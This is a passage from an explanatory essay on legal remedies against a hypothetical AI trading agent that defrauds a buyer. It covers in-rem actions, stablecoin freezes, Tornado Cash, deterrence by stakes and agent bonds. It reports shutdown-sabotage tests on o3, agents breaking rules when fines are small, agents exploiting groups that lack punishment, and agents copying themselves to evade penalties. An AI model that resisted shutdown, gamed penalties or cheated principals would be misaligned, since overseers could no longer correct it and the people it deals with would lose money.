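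The firm couldn't get around this by submitting its complaint through K's chat window and waiting for a default judgment, because a federal court has to examine its own jurisdiction before entering one. In the Ooki case, the judge could point to token holders who had voted in the United States and founders who had promoted the business there. If the agent had no owner, the firm would have no such people to point to, only the $40,000 in the wallet.

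## Can a court act against the agent's assets when it has no defendant?

A court can rule on who is entitled to the $40,000 in K's wallet even if nobody appears to defend the case, because the law allows some lawsuits against property itself. But the money will move only if some person or company can carry out the ruling, and that depends mostly on what kind of asset the wallet holds.

### How a ship can be a defendant

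An action in rem is a lawsuit against a thing, such as a ship or a sum of money, rather than its owner. Suppose a freighter sinks a fishing boat, and the freighter's owner is a shell company on another continent. Under maritime law, the fisherman's claim attaches to the freighter at the moment of the collision and stays attached even if the owner sells the ship. When the freighter enters a port where he can sue, he asks the court to arrest it, and a court officer takes custody. The owner can free the ship by appearing and posting security for the claim. If the owner stays away, the court can order a sale and pay the fisherman from the proceeds, as Leibo and colleagues explain.

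A classic American statement of the reasoning is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1844 decision in *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel*. The brig left New York in 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, but its captain began firing on other ships and forcing them to stop. An American warship seized the brig in Brazil. Although the government admitted that the owners had never authorized the attacks, the Court let it take the brig.

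The Court treated the brig as the offender "from the necessity of the case", because it saw no other adequate way to suppress such wrongs or ensure that victims were compensated. It didn't believe that a ship could be wicked, and it quoted an earlier opinion in which John Marshall wrote that "inanimate matter can commit no offence".

The same necessity exists with K, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. But while maritime law gives the fisherman a claim on the freighter, no comparable rule gives a buyer of supplies a claim on the seller's wallet. American and English courts can, however, treat someone who obtains money by fraud as holding it in trust for the victim, who can then follow it from wallet to wallet. If the sale was a fraud, the firm can argue that the $40,000 is still its own money. If the seller merely failed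 to deliver, the firm is an ordinary creditor, with no better right to the wallet than any other creditor of K's owner.

This argument is harder to make if K has no owner, because fraud requires someone who intended to deceive. The firm might then argue that it paid by mistake, since it thought it had a contract but there was nobody to contract with.

### Forfeiture when nobody knows the culprit

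Governments already bring actions in rem against cryptocurrency. In civil forfeiture, the government asks a court for title to property connected with a crime, without having to convict anyone first. *United States returns over $680,000 in stolen cryptocurrency using civil asset forfeiture*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia, describes a case close to K's. In March 2023 an unidentified person tried to exploit a bug in the software of SafeMoon, a cryptocurrency company. An automated trading program detected the transaction before it went through and made the profitable trade first, so more than $8.5 million went to the program's operator instead. Within hours, the operator threatened to keep everything unless SafeMoon gave up a share, and SafeMoon agreed to 20%.

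The FBI seized about half of that 20% from accounts at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Nobody has identified the operator or the original attacker, so prosecutors brought the case against the money itself. Anyone with a claim to the money could contest the case, and the government had to prove its own claim. The money is now going to SafeMoon's bankruptcy trustee.

The forfeiture recovered about a tenth of what SafeMoon had lost, and it worked because the operator had left the money at an exchange that could hand it over. The firm also can't start a civil forfeiture itself. It would have to persuade a prosecutor to take the case, and $40,000 is a small sum unless K has cheated other people too.

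### Lawsuits against persons unknown

The firm can start its own lawsuit without knowing the defendant's name. In the United States this is called a "John Doe" lawsuit, and in England the firm sues "persons unknown", whom it describes by what they did. Courts in either country can freeze assets before the defendant learns of the case, which matters because a person or program that is warned can empty a wallet in seconds.

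In January 2022 a hacker took almost $8 million from LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange in Liechtenstein. Investigators traced some of it through Tornado Cash, a mixer, which pools users' deposits, to a wallet whose holder had exchanged part of the money for USDC. USDC is a stablecoin that its issuer promises to redeem for one dollar. LCX sued in New York, where the consortium that ran USDC's software was based. The defendants included John Doe and the coins themselves. The consortium froze 1,274,249 USDC in the wallet under a court order on June 2, 2022.

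LCX still had to notify whoever controlled the wallet. With the court's permission, its lawyers created a token containing a link to the court papers and sent it to the wallet four days after the freeze. In *LCX AG v 1.274M U.S. Dollar Coin* (2022), the Supreme Court of New York County, a trial court despite its name, held that this was proper service. The holder had used the wallet as recently as May 31, and someone with nearly $1.3 million in a wallet would probably look at it again.

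A total of 256 people had clicked the link by June 15, which proves little because the token was on a public ledger. But two lawyers appeared for the unnamed defendants that same day. The court later gave the law firm 48 hours to name its client, because the confidentiality of legal advice doesn't cover the client's identity.

How much LCX got back is less clear. In an update during the lawsuit, LCX (2022) announced that about 60% of the stolen funds were frozen, including 500 ether (Ethereum's own currency) at the exchange Coinbase. The two freezes LCX described add up to much less than 60%, and LCX gave no figure for money returned.

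The English High Court allowed service by token the same summer, in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*. Fabrizio D'Aloia had lost stablecoins worth about £2.5 million to a fake trading site. After a trial in 2024, the court accepted that a stablecoin is property that a fraud victim can trace. D'Aloia still lost against Bitkub, a Thai exchange, because he hadn't proved that any of his coins had reached it. The firm has an easier task with the $40,000 if that money never left the wallet the firm paid, but it would face D'Aloia's problem with the $260,000 that was moved out of the wallet.

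A hidden principal who checks the wallet would learn of the case from a token sent to K. If K is ownerless, only a program would receive the token. New York requires a method of service "reasonably calculated" to inform the defendant, and the firm could meet that standard without knowing whether a defendant exists. An action in rem suits an ownerless agent better, since the court can publish a notice to anyone who might claim the money and then decide who has the best right to it.

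### Who can carry out the order

Andrew Balthazor, one of LCX's lawyers, explained in The Block's *You've been airdropped* (2022) that the plan worked because a third party controlled the token's rules. Suppose first that K's $40,000 is in USDC. Circle, which issues USDC, can stop the coins from being moved by adding K's address to a blacklist in the token's software, and it doesn't need K's private key to do so. According to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026), the GENIUS Act of 2025 requires American issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful court order.

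Stablecoin issuers often use their power to freeze tokens. According to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, made its largest freeze up to then in January 2026, when it froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. Tether says it has frozen about $4.7 billion in total. Estimates of how much Circle, another issuer, has frozen range from AMLBot's $109 million to more than $1 billion in *StableAML* (2026).

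The freeze may come too late. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* that at least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses that issuers blacklisted on Ethereum were already empty when the freeze took effect. Circle's policy is to freeze only when legally compelled to, whereas Tether sometimes acts on a police request. The firm would lose more time if K held USDC than if it held USDT, though Circle's policy gives honest customers more protection against mistakes.

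A freeze also doesn't compensate anyone. In August 2025 Circle obeyed a Wisconsin court and froze about 381,000 USDC that a scammer had taken from a man after courting him by text message. In December a judge ordered Circle to cancel those coins and issue new ones to the sheriff. According to ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, Circle replied that it was technically unable to do this, and prosecutors charged the company with a misdemeanor. Circle called the charge meritless and denied that the Wisconsin court had jurisdiction.

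Tether can destroy coins in a wallet and issue replacements. It told ICIJ that it had reissued $1.1 billion this way. New York prosecutors point out that Circle profits from leaving coins frozen instead, because it keeps earning interest on the dollars behind them. Circle has since mentioned an agreement in general terms with federal prosecutors on a workaround, in which some coins would stay frozen permanently and victims would get new ones. If the firm wins a judgment against K's USDC, it will need something like that workaround to collect.

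Victims can also wait years. After hackers robbed the service Multichain in 2023, Circle froze three wallets under an American seizure warrant. The Justice Department later gave up the warrant because it couldn't identify the hackers, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Multichain liquidators win key ruling*. In October 2025 a New York bankruptcy court ordered Circle to keep the wallets frozen while Multichain's liquidators pursued the $63 million in them, according to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025). A group of American investors also claimed the money.

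If K's money is at an exchange, the exchange is a better target than an issuer, because it usually keeps its customers' keys and so can both freeze and pay out any kind of asset. K's $40,000 is in a wallet that K alone controls, so no exchange can freeze it or pay it out. But one of the payments that made up the missing $260,000 did reach an exchange, and if that account still has money in it, an order against the exchange may be worth more to the firm than one against the wallet.

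Computing hosts and domain registrars can cut an agent off, but that doesn't compensate its victims. A registrar can disable K's web address, as the court ordered in the Ooki case, and that may protect future customers. A host can shut down the server, but if the only copy of the private key is erased in the process, no one will ever be able to move the $40,000. The firm should therefore first ask the court to have the host preserve a copy of the server's contents. If the key is in an ordinary file on the server, a court appointee could use it to send the money to the firm. This won't work if the key is in a sealed processor, because the host can't read it there.

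### If only the private key can move the money

Suppose K's agent had exchanged the $40,000 for ether, which has no issuer and no blacklist. A judge can declare that the ether belongs to the firm, but no one can move it without K's private key.

If investigators find a person who has the key, the judge can order that person to sign and jail them for refusing. If the agent has no owner, the judge has no person to order. The agent could obey if someone had designed it to follow court orders, but the firm couldn't count on that.

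It is also unclear which court has power over the ether. The *Malek Adhel* was in Baltimore when the case began there. LCX could sue in New York because the consortium was there. English judges have often treated a cryptocurrency as located where its owner lives or does business, but a court can't apply that test when the owner is unknown or there is no owner.

The firm would have to wait for the ether to reach someone who can obey a court order. It could send its judgment to the large exchanges and the companies that trace cryptocurrency for them, so that an exchange would notice a deposit from K. A hidden principal who wants to spend the money on rent will probably need an exchange eventually, but an agent that only buys computing might spend the whole $40,000 without using one.

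### Tornado Cash and software that nobody can own

Tornado Cash, the mixer that LCX's hacker used, became the subject of the leading American case on software that no one can control. It consists of programs on Ethereum called smart contracts. Its developers could originally change these programs, but in 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed everyone's control over at least twenty of them.

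In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury had concluded that the mixer helped launder more than $455 million for Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, according to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The mixer's programs kept running, and North Korea could still withdraw its money.

Six users challenged the financial sanctions and won in the Fifth Circuit in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The statute lets the President block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The court reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that ownership requires at least some control, such as the ability to keep others out. The twenty programs weren't property because nobody could change them, remove them, or stop anyone from using them.

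The Treasury also argued that the programs were a kind of contract, and the trial judge had compared them to a vending machine. The Fifth Circuit replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. A contract needs at least two parties, and a user of these programs had no other party to contract with.

The court didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an organization that the Treasury could target, and its reasoning doesn't apply to programs that somebody can still change. It acknowledged that leaving some uncontrollable technology beyond the Treasury's reach has "real-world downsides", but it left the remedy to Congress.

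The Treasury didn't appeal. In March 2025 it removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist and described the removal as discretionary (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). On the same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told the trial court that the dispute was now moot (*Notice*, 2025). The users objected because they wanted a ruling that would keep the restrictions from coming back. In April the judge declared the blacklisting unlawful (MLex, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*, 2025) and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it (Keely, *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2025).

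*Van Loon* shouldn't stop a court from awarding K's ether to the firm. Whoever has the private key can spend the ether and keep everyone else from doing so, and nobody had that kind of control over the twenty programs. A person could still own an abandoned wallet, just as they could own an abandoned ship. The decision would matter more if the agent ran as unchangeable code on a blockchain, because a court that followed *Van Loon* might conclude that the program wasn't property that anyone could seize. Agents like K's, which run on a server, don't raise that problem because whoever controls the server can usually alter or delete them.

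The court's remarks about contracts are less favorable to the firm, because they support the view that a deal with an ownerless agent isn't a contract.

### Innocent owners and absent defendants

The owners of the *Malek Adhel* lost their ship because of what their captain did. They kept the cargo, since the piracy statute covered only the vessel and they had done nothing wrong. In 2000, Congress added a defense for innocent owners in most federal forfeitures. An owner can now keep the property by proving that they didn't know about the crime, or that they did what they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. If a hacker had hijacked K's agent, its owner might use this defense against a forfeiture, but would have to come forward to do so.

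The wallet may also hold other people's money. Suppose a second customer paid K $100,000 and also received nothing. If neither victim can show whose money remains, a court might divide the $40,000 in proportion to their losses, which would give the firm $30,000 and the other customer $10,000. If the firm sues alone and collects everything, the second customer may not hear about it until the money is gone.

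Freezes can also affect people with no connection to a dispute. In March 2026, Circle froze 16 wallets because of a sealed civil case in New York, without warning their owners. AMLBot, which sells tools for checking cryptocurrency transactions, found that most of the identified wallets belonged to businesses such as casinos and payment processors. One was part of a bridge that thousands of people used to move coins between Ethereum and another network, and their withdrawals of USDC stopped. AMLBot thinks the most likely cause was that software for grouping wallets by their transactions misidentified the bridge as one party's account. *'Crypto's Sherlock' Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze* (Basu, 2026) reports that Circle had unfrozen five of the 16 within days.

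A hearing where both sides argued might have caught that mistake beforehand. In the LCX case, the unnamed defendants' lawyers challenged the tracing evidence, and the judge had to explain why she accepted it. K's agent can't hire a lawyer to do the same because it isn't a legal person, and a New York judge would ask any lawyer who appeared for it to identify the client.

A hidden principal may have a real defense, for example that they shipped the goods and a carrier lost them. But like Ooki's token holders, they have a good reason to stay away, because appearing to defend the $40,000 would expose them to a claim for the other $260,000. So if nobody appears, the judge can't conclude that K has no owner or that the firm's story is true.

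Judges can compensate for some of this. They can require a plaintiff who asks for a secret freeze to disclose the weaknesses in its case and to post a bond for any harm the freeze does. They can also appoint a lawyer to argue for the absent owner, or an independent expert to check the tracing. These precautions cost little relative to a $63 million claim, but they could consume most of the $40,000 in K's case. A judge there might do better to publish a notice, hold the money for six months, and then pay the firm on condition that it returns the money if someone proves a better claim.

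## Would penalties deter an agent that can copy itself and change keys?

Whoever controls K can abandon it and start again under a new key for free, so taking away only the key would deter almost no one. A penalty has to take something that a new key can't replace, such as money that the agent or its backer locked up in advance. If a person is behind K, a large enough loss would probably deter them. If nobody is, whether a penalty works depends on what the agent is trying to achieve, and the few relevant experiments have given mixed results.

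### Four reasons to penalize an agent

Leibo and colleagues list four purposes that penalties on an AI could serve: deterring misconduct, taking a faulty system out of operation, correcting it, and satisfying people's need to see justice done. Only deterrence requires an agent to weigh a future loss before it acts. Cutting off K's server stops the agent even if it receives no explanation. The firm might get some satisfaction from seeing a court empty K's wallet, though perhaps less if it suspects a person is secretly running the program.

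Correction is harder because something in the agent has to change after the penalty. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) contrasts an employee who behaves better because her career is at risk with a model that engineers repair as an artifact after an incident. An ownerless agent has no engineers, so a penalty can correct it only if the agent notices the penalty, remembers it and changes its plans.

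Many agents remember nothing from one session to the next. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, addresses this with escalating penalties, from warnings and slower access to suspensions and bans. These may deter agents that respond to penalties, and they limit the damage others can do. The operator doesn't need to know which kind of agent it is dealing with, which is useful when it knows only a key.

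### When cheating stops paying

Let G be the gain from misconduct, p the chance of getting caught, and S the stake, which is money that an agent or its backer locks up in advance and forfeits for misconduct. Getting caught also ruins the name under which the agent trades. Suppose that this identity is worth V in future profits, and that building a new one that customers trust equally would cost c. The agent can give up V or pay c to start over, whichever is cheaper. Misconduct therefore fails to pay only if

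p × (S + min(V, c)) > G

In K's case, G is $300,000. Suppose that p is 0.5, and that customers trust a new key as readily as they trusted K, so c is zero. If a court can reach only the $40,000 in the wallet, the expected loss is 0.5 × $40,000, or $20,000. For the expected loss to exceed the gain from fraud, the stake would have to be more than $600,000, twice the price of the contract. Even $20,000 is a high estimate, because nobody has locked K's wallet and K can empty it at any time.

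This simplified illustration assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average profit, knows p, and keeps the $300,000 even after getting caught. If a court could take back the $300,000 as well, a stake of just over $300,000 would be enough. The formula also treats p as fixed, but a larger penalty may lower the chance of getting caught, because penalizing only detected misconduct can favor concealment, as Hochberg (2026) argues in *Fixed or just hidden?*. If p fell to 0.1, the stake would have to exceed $3 million.

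Raising c helps too. If an equally trusted identity cost $100,000 to build, and K's present one was worth at least that much, the necessary stake would fall from $600,000 to $500,000. Humans can't easily take on a new identity, because they can't easily change their fingerprints or their friends. Leibo and colleagues call this difficulty "identity friction" and point out that AI agents lack it. A penalized agent can copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company can close it and reopen the same business under another name. Leibo and colleagues conclude that any institution that wants to hold agents accountable has to create the friction artificially.

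Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) studies the same problem among people online, who can drop a bad name and pick a new one. If everyone treats newcomers well, a cheat can always become a newcomer again. Cooperation survives if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have a good record. This raises c, but it also burdens honest newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in their model, no stable pattern of behavior can sustain significantly more cooperation than paying dues does, even though dues deter cheats by a method that also makes honest newcomers suffer. In the model, many players meet repeatedly at random, live for a limited time, can change identities, and occasionally make mistakes.

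Dues probably work less well on software than on people. An operator can start a hundred keys on the same day, let each build a modest record, and discard one after each fraud. Dues are also useless where agents can fake a record for a few cents, as they can in Ethereum's agent registry.

### Aiming the penalty at the right agent

The formula assumes that the agent that decides to cheat also bears the loss. This requires identifying each AI agent as a lasting unit with its own goals, distinct from other agents, which Arbel and colleagues call "thick identity". They illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before anyone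 can take it. In that case, only a penalty on both twins will work.

Copies of an agent could resemble either pair. Suppose that K's agent copied itself before the fraud, gave the copy a new key, L, and sent L the missing $260,000. If the copies share a goal, such as maximizing their combined earnings, emptying K's wallet costs them $40,000 but L can keep operating. If K's agent cared only about its own earnings, it wouldn't have sent L the money. The firm would see the payment to L but couldn't tell from it whether L was a copy, an accomplice or an innocent supplier.

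Swarms are harder still, because an agent may split a task among dozens of subagents, built on several companies' models, which may or may not share the same goals. The subagent that decided to keep the firm's money may have existed for only twenty minutes. Long-lived agents pose the opposite problem. An agent that gradually replaces its model, instructions and memories may have different goals by the time a court penalizes it. Agents can also merge, and nobody has settled whether the merged agent should bear the penalties of both. Arbel and colleagues add that behavior is an unreliable guide to goals, since two agents can act alike for different reasons.

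There is a little evidence on whether models care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behavior, told models to let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine". Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their self-interest to copies of themselves. Changes in wording are weak evidence for this, because a model might just be reacting to a more dramatic prompt. Also, o3 is now an old model.

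One proposed solution is to penalize a company that the programs run, instead of trying to sort the programs. The theory is that AIs would share control of the company's money only with other AIs that have the same goals.

### Do agents respond to losses?

Deterring an agent directly is difficult if it owns nothing, because it has little to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs should be able to make contracts and hold property, partly because humans and AIs otherwise have reason to try to disempower each other. Courts could then deter AIs as they deter companies, by threatening to take their property. Arbel and colleagues add that agents already change how they do a task when a tool fails or a machine is slow, and that a fine would give them another reason to change. They compare a law that penalizes only an agent's owner to one that punishes only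 Wal-Mart when an employee commits murder. The employee knows what he is planning and can stop himself more easily than the company can.

K already controls money, even though the law doesn't recognize K as the money's owner. K's agent therefore has something to lose, but the threat of losing it can deter misconduct only if honest behavior keeps the money safe. If anyone could take an ownerless agent's funds at any time, the agent would gain nothing by behaving well.

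A penalty also deters an agent only if the agent minds the loss. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents, all running on a Grok model, could punch, intimidate, steal from and burn out one another. In one study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and the software penalized offenders whose guilt it could prove. Anchor, an agent instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", received 54 of the 57 penalties. Across all penalized agents, the median time from a penalty to the next crime was one hour of game time. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict it wanted.

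The other nine agents were more responsive. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record of every action made proof nearly certain. These numbers are small. The prompt in the signed-record runs also told the agents that proof was certain, which may have influenced them as much as the record did.

The study never made crime unprofitable, though. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even with signed records. The penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points to outweigh the gain. An agent that cared only about influence might therefore have kept offending too. Anchor's reasoning suggests that a larger penalty wouldn't have stopped it, but nobody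 tested one.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides a better test of whether models weigh fines. It had twelve models choose a supplier of toner cartridges for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. When the prompt mentioned no fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. When the prompt mentioned a $2,400 fine and said that an audit was unlikely, its compliance fell to 34%. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, compliance returned to 100%.

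This is roughly what the deterrence condition predicts for someone who cares only about money. With a gain of $2,400 and a fine of the same size, breaking the rule is profitable on average unless an audit is certain. The prediction fails for the prompt without a fine, where the model obeyed even though it had nothing to lose. The small fine seems to have made the model treat the rule as one it could pay to break. Something similar happened in a study of daycare centers, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine. Five of the twelve models always obeyed, even with the small fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but a fall from 100% to 34% is unlikely to be chance.

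The fine in this experiment would have fallen on the agent's employer, so the experiment is a good model of K if a hidden principal owns the wallet, because K's agent would also be weighing its principal's money. It is a poor guide to an ownerless agent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) provides the closest evidence on agents' own losses, from a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Among people, the option to punish those who contribute too little raises last-round contributions by about twelve tokens. Among AI agents, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. But the tokens were worthless outside the game, and the same players stayed together throughout, so nobody could escape a punishment by changing names.

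Foresight can also work against deterrence. According to *PAVE* (2026), researchers in 2025 let AI agents choose between a group that punished freeloaders and a group that didn't. Agents built on GPT-4o joined the group with punishments and cooperated. Agents built on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, chose the group without punishments and exploited it. An agent that plans as well as they did would probably choose a marketplace that requires no stake.

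A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent knows about it, so publicity matters. Okamoto and colleagues found that mentioning a fine on another company's agent raised the compliance of xAI's Grok from 8% to 92%, and that of Gemini from 12% to 80%, when the fine was small and the rule neutrally worded. It is less clear whether disapproval works without a fine. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that nobody knows whether signals of disapproval from other agents change an agent's later behavior.

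An agent's goals also have to last long enough for a penalty to deter it. In the same toner experiment, with the neutral wording and the small fine, no model obeyed more than 9% of the time once an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. If one sentence from a user can change what an agent is willing to risk, a stake that is large enough when it is set may be too small later.

Some people doubt that the attempt is wise. DeBardeleben thinks today's systems mostly lack lasting interests of their own, and that an agent can predict a bad consequence and still cause it if its task rewards doing so. Future agents might care about staying in operation, but they might also resist shutdown or hide their faults. This seems the most serious objection for K, because an agent that cares enough about its future to fear a penalty also has a good reason to keep a second key ready.

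### Making a penalty harder to escape

Stakes are the most promising method because they don't depend on knowing who is behind the key. If a person put up the $600,000, that person loses it, and the money could help compensate the firm. The cost is modest for an honest seller with enough capital, since locking up $600,000 for a month at 5% interest costs $2,500. But a seller without the capital can't trade at all. Friedman and Resnick found the same drawback in entry fees, which let people trust newcomers but exclude those who would earn too little to cover the fee.

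A stake also has to cover everything an agent could steal before anyone catches it. If K signed ten $300,000 contracts in the same week, it could steal $3 million, and at p = 0.5 the stake would have to exceed $6 million. The marketplace holding the stake would need to limit how many contracts K could have open at once, including those signed elsewhere, which the marketplace may not be able to see.

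*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes letting agents that own nothing stake their reputations instead. This is hard to reconcile with Xu's view that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent. The proposal also works only if a reputation is hard to replace, but Xu's agents issue their own identities.

Whoever decides when an agent forfeits its stake may be dishonest. In another of their studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organizations, one of which ran the town's platform and followed a script for cheating. That organization rejected all 42 complaints from agents and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations against them. When each organization could check a shared signed record for itself, none of the false accusations succeeded. Two of the researchers designed the record-keeping system and all three designed the rules it enforces, so they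 have an interest in the result. Such a record would help the firm less, because it could prove that the firm paid but not that the supplies never arrived.

Revocation is weaker. Nobody granted K its key, so nobody can cancel the key, but a registry can cancel K's registration, and marketplaces can refuse unregistered agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes milder versions, such as making an agent with a poor score less likely to win valuable business. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the companies that run large AI models could check a register of penalized agents before serving anyone. These companies are few and easy to find, but an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machine doesn't need them.

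The harshest form of exclusion is outlawry. Medieval courts could withdraw the law's protection from a person, so that anyone could punish him without breaking the law. In the version Leibo and colleagues describe, other agents would have to refuse to deal with an outlawed agent or risk penalties, and the system could let them seize its assets without liability. This would enforce the rules without a powerful state, but it would also reward false accusations, because a thief could claim that the victim was an outlaw. A hidden principal with a good defense would also lose everything without a hearing.

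A banned agent can return the next day under a new key, so a list of banned keys is close to useless on its own. Marketplaces would need a list of approved keys instead, and every new agent would have to earn a place on it, which brings back Friedman and Resnick's dues. Letting a banned agent earn its way back would help. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a scheme in which the agents that deal with an offender narrow its standing in proportion to the breach and restore it after the offender has put things right. If repaying the firm restored K's standing, K's agent might choose to repay, provided that building a new identity would cost more.

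Non-transferable identities would make it harder for a banned agent to buy an identity with a good reputation, but they don't stop it from creating a new one. To address that, Friedman and Resnick discuss free pseudonyms that nobody can replace, and describe how to issue them with standard encryption. The registrar would have to tie each pseudonym to something an applicant can't easily duplicate. An agent has no obvious equivalent of a human's body, so its identity would have to depend on a person, a company or a particular chip. Leibo and colleagues also worry that poor people might sell their credentials to AIs that need a new identity.

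Penalties could instead follow an agent's lineage. A blockchain can record which agent created which, so a registry could put K's descendants on probation, or refuse to register them unless another agent with a good record agreed to supervise them. Leibo and colleagues would also allow weaker penalties for an agent's supervisors and coworkers if they failed to monitor it. If copies share a goal, penalizing descendants is the penalty on both twins that Arbel and colleagues call for. If they don't, it punishes agents for acts they had no part in and gives K's agent no reason to stop. It also depends on agents recording their copies honestly, and K's agent could start a copy on another machine with a new wallet and leave its parentage blank. A registry could suspect every agent of unknown parentage, but most of them would be ordinary newcomers.

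The firm could also have reduced the gain from cheating. If it had paid K in installments of $15,000, each after the previous delivery, K could have stolen only $15,000 at a time. At p = 0.5 and with a free new key, a locked stake of just over $30,000 would then have made the theft unprofitable, as long as K wasn't also stealing from other customers. If the firm had paid only after delivery, K would have had nothing to steal, so the firm wouldn't have needed to deter it.

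## Where could compensation for victims come from?

Destroying K's key or ruining its reputation would not compensate the firm. The most reliable source of compensation is money that someone locked up before the deal. This protects customers, who can refuse to deal without it. A stranger whose property an agent damages never had that choice, so she needs an insurer or a fund that pays whether or not anyone finds the agent's owner. In 2026, however, many insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies.

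### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes people who can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one, because they lose $30,000 either way. Such people tend to take too many risks and too little care, and the victim of the larger accident ends up $70,000 short. The firm is in the same position as that victim, since the $40,000 in K's wallet covers only about 13% of its loss.

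K's owner may be both unable to pay and impossible to find. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that earlier writers had treated these as the same problem. Suppose the firm has a 30% chance of finding the owner, who has $100,000 besides the wallet. The firm can then expect to recover the $40,000 in the wallet plus 0.3 × $100,000, or $70,000 in total, before paying its investigators and lawyers. Even if it were certain to find the owner, it would recover only $140,000, so better tracing alone won't fully compensate victims.

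Voluntary insurance will not provide the compensation either. Shavell observes that if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise have to bear. For an owner who can lose only the $40,000 in K's wallet, the share would be 87%. The people least able to pay therefore have the least reason to insure. Kovac (2021) warns that the same problem could undermine liability law if AI develops in ways its designers didn't intend.

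Shavell's remedies for uncompensated victims are to require potential wrongdoers to hold assets or insurance, to hold a wealthier party liable for the harm they cause, to have victims insure themselves, or to set up a public fund. People have proposed a version of each for AI agents.

### A fund or bond behind each agent

Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", meaning capital or insurance that an agent must have on record to cover the damage it might do. In Roman law a slave was not a legal person, but a master could give a slave a fund to trade with, called a *peculium*. The master was liable for the slave's business debts up to the value of the fund, or for the whole debt if the slave had acted on the master's direct orders (*Operational Agency*). Heine and Quintavalla (2023) also draw lessons for AI from Roman law in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*.

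K's wallet, which holds $40,000, already resembles a peculium, but it is too small and K can empty it at any time. A Roman creditor who wanted more than the fund contained had to go after the master, and the firm can't find anyone in that position behind K. Leibo and colleagues offer the idea for cases in which someone can identify the responsible human, so it doesn't solve the problem when that human is absent.

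A bond is harder to empty, because someone else holds the money. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a working one on a blockchain in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. Despite the title, it is a bond rather than insurance, since nobody pools risks. The company that runs an agent registers a promise, for instance that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It then deposits a reserve of, say, 1 ether, which pays out 0.1 ether for each proven breach. While the agent works, software logs each action and sends the user a signed hash of the log so far.

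A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and pays a deposit, which discourages frivolous claims. The company has three days to send the full log to an independent verifier. If the log shows a breach, doesn't match the hashes or never arrives, the user gets the payout. Otherwise the company keeps the user's deposit. This is considerably better than the usual process, where customers may have to get the evidence from the company they are claiming against. Hua and colleagues add that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions.

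In tests on three benchmarks, the system caught at least one breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. That rose to 79.8% after the researchers changed some of the agents' software to record things like a user's permission as structured data instead of ordinary conversation. The system raised false alarms in about 7% of clean runs. Detection varied widely by task. The system caught more than 90% of successful attacks that planted instructions for the agent, but only 16% to 19% of the runs with breaches in customer-service tasks, which are closer to K's business. Structured records raised the customer-service figure to around 60%.

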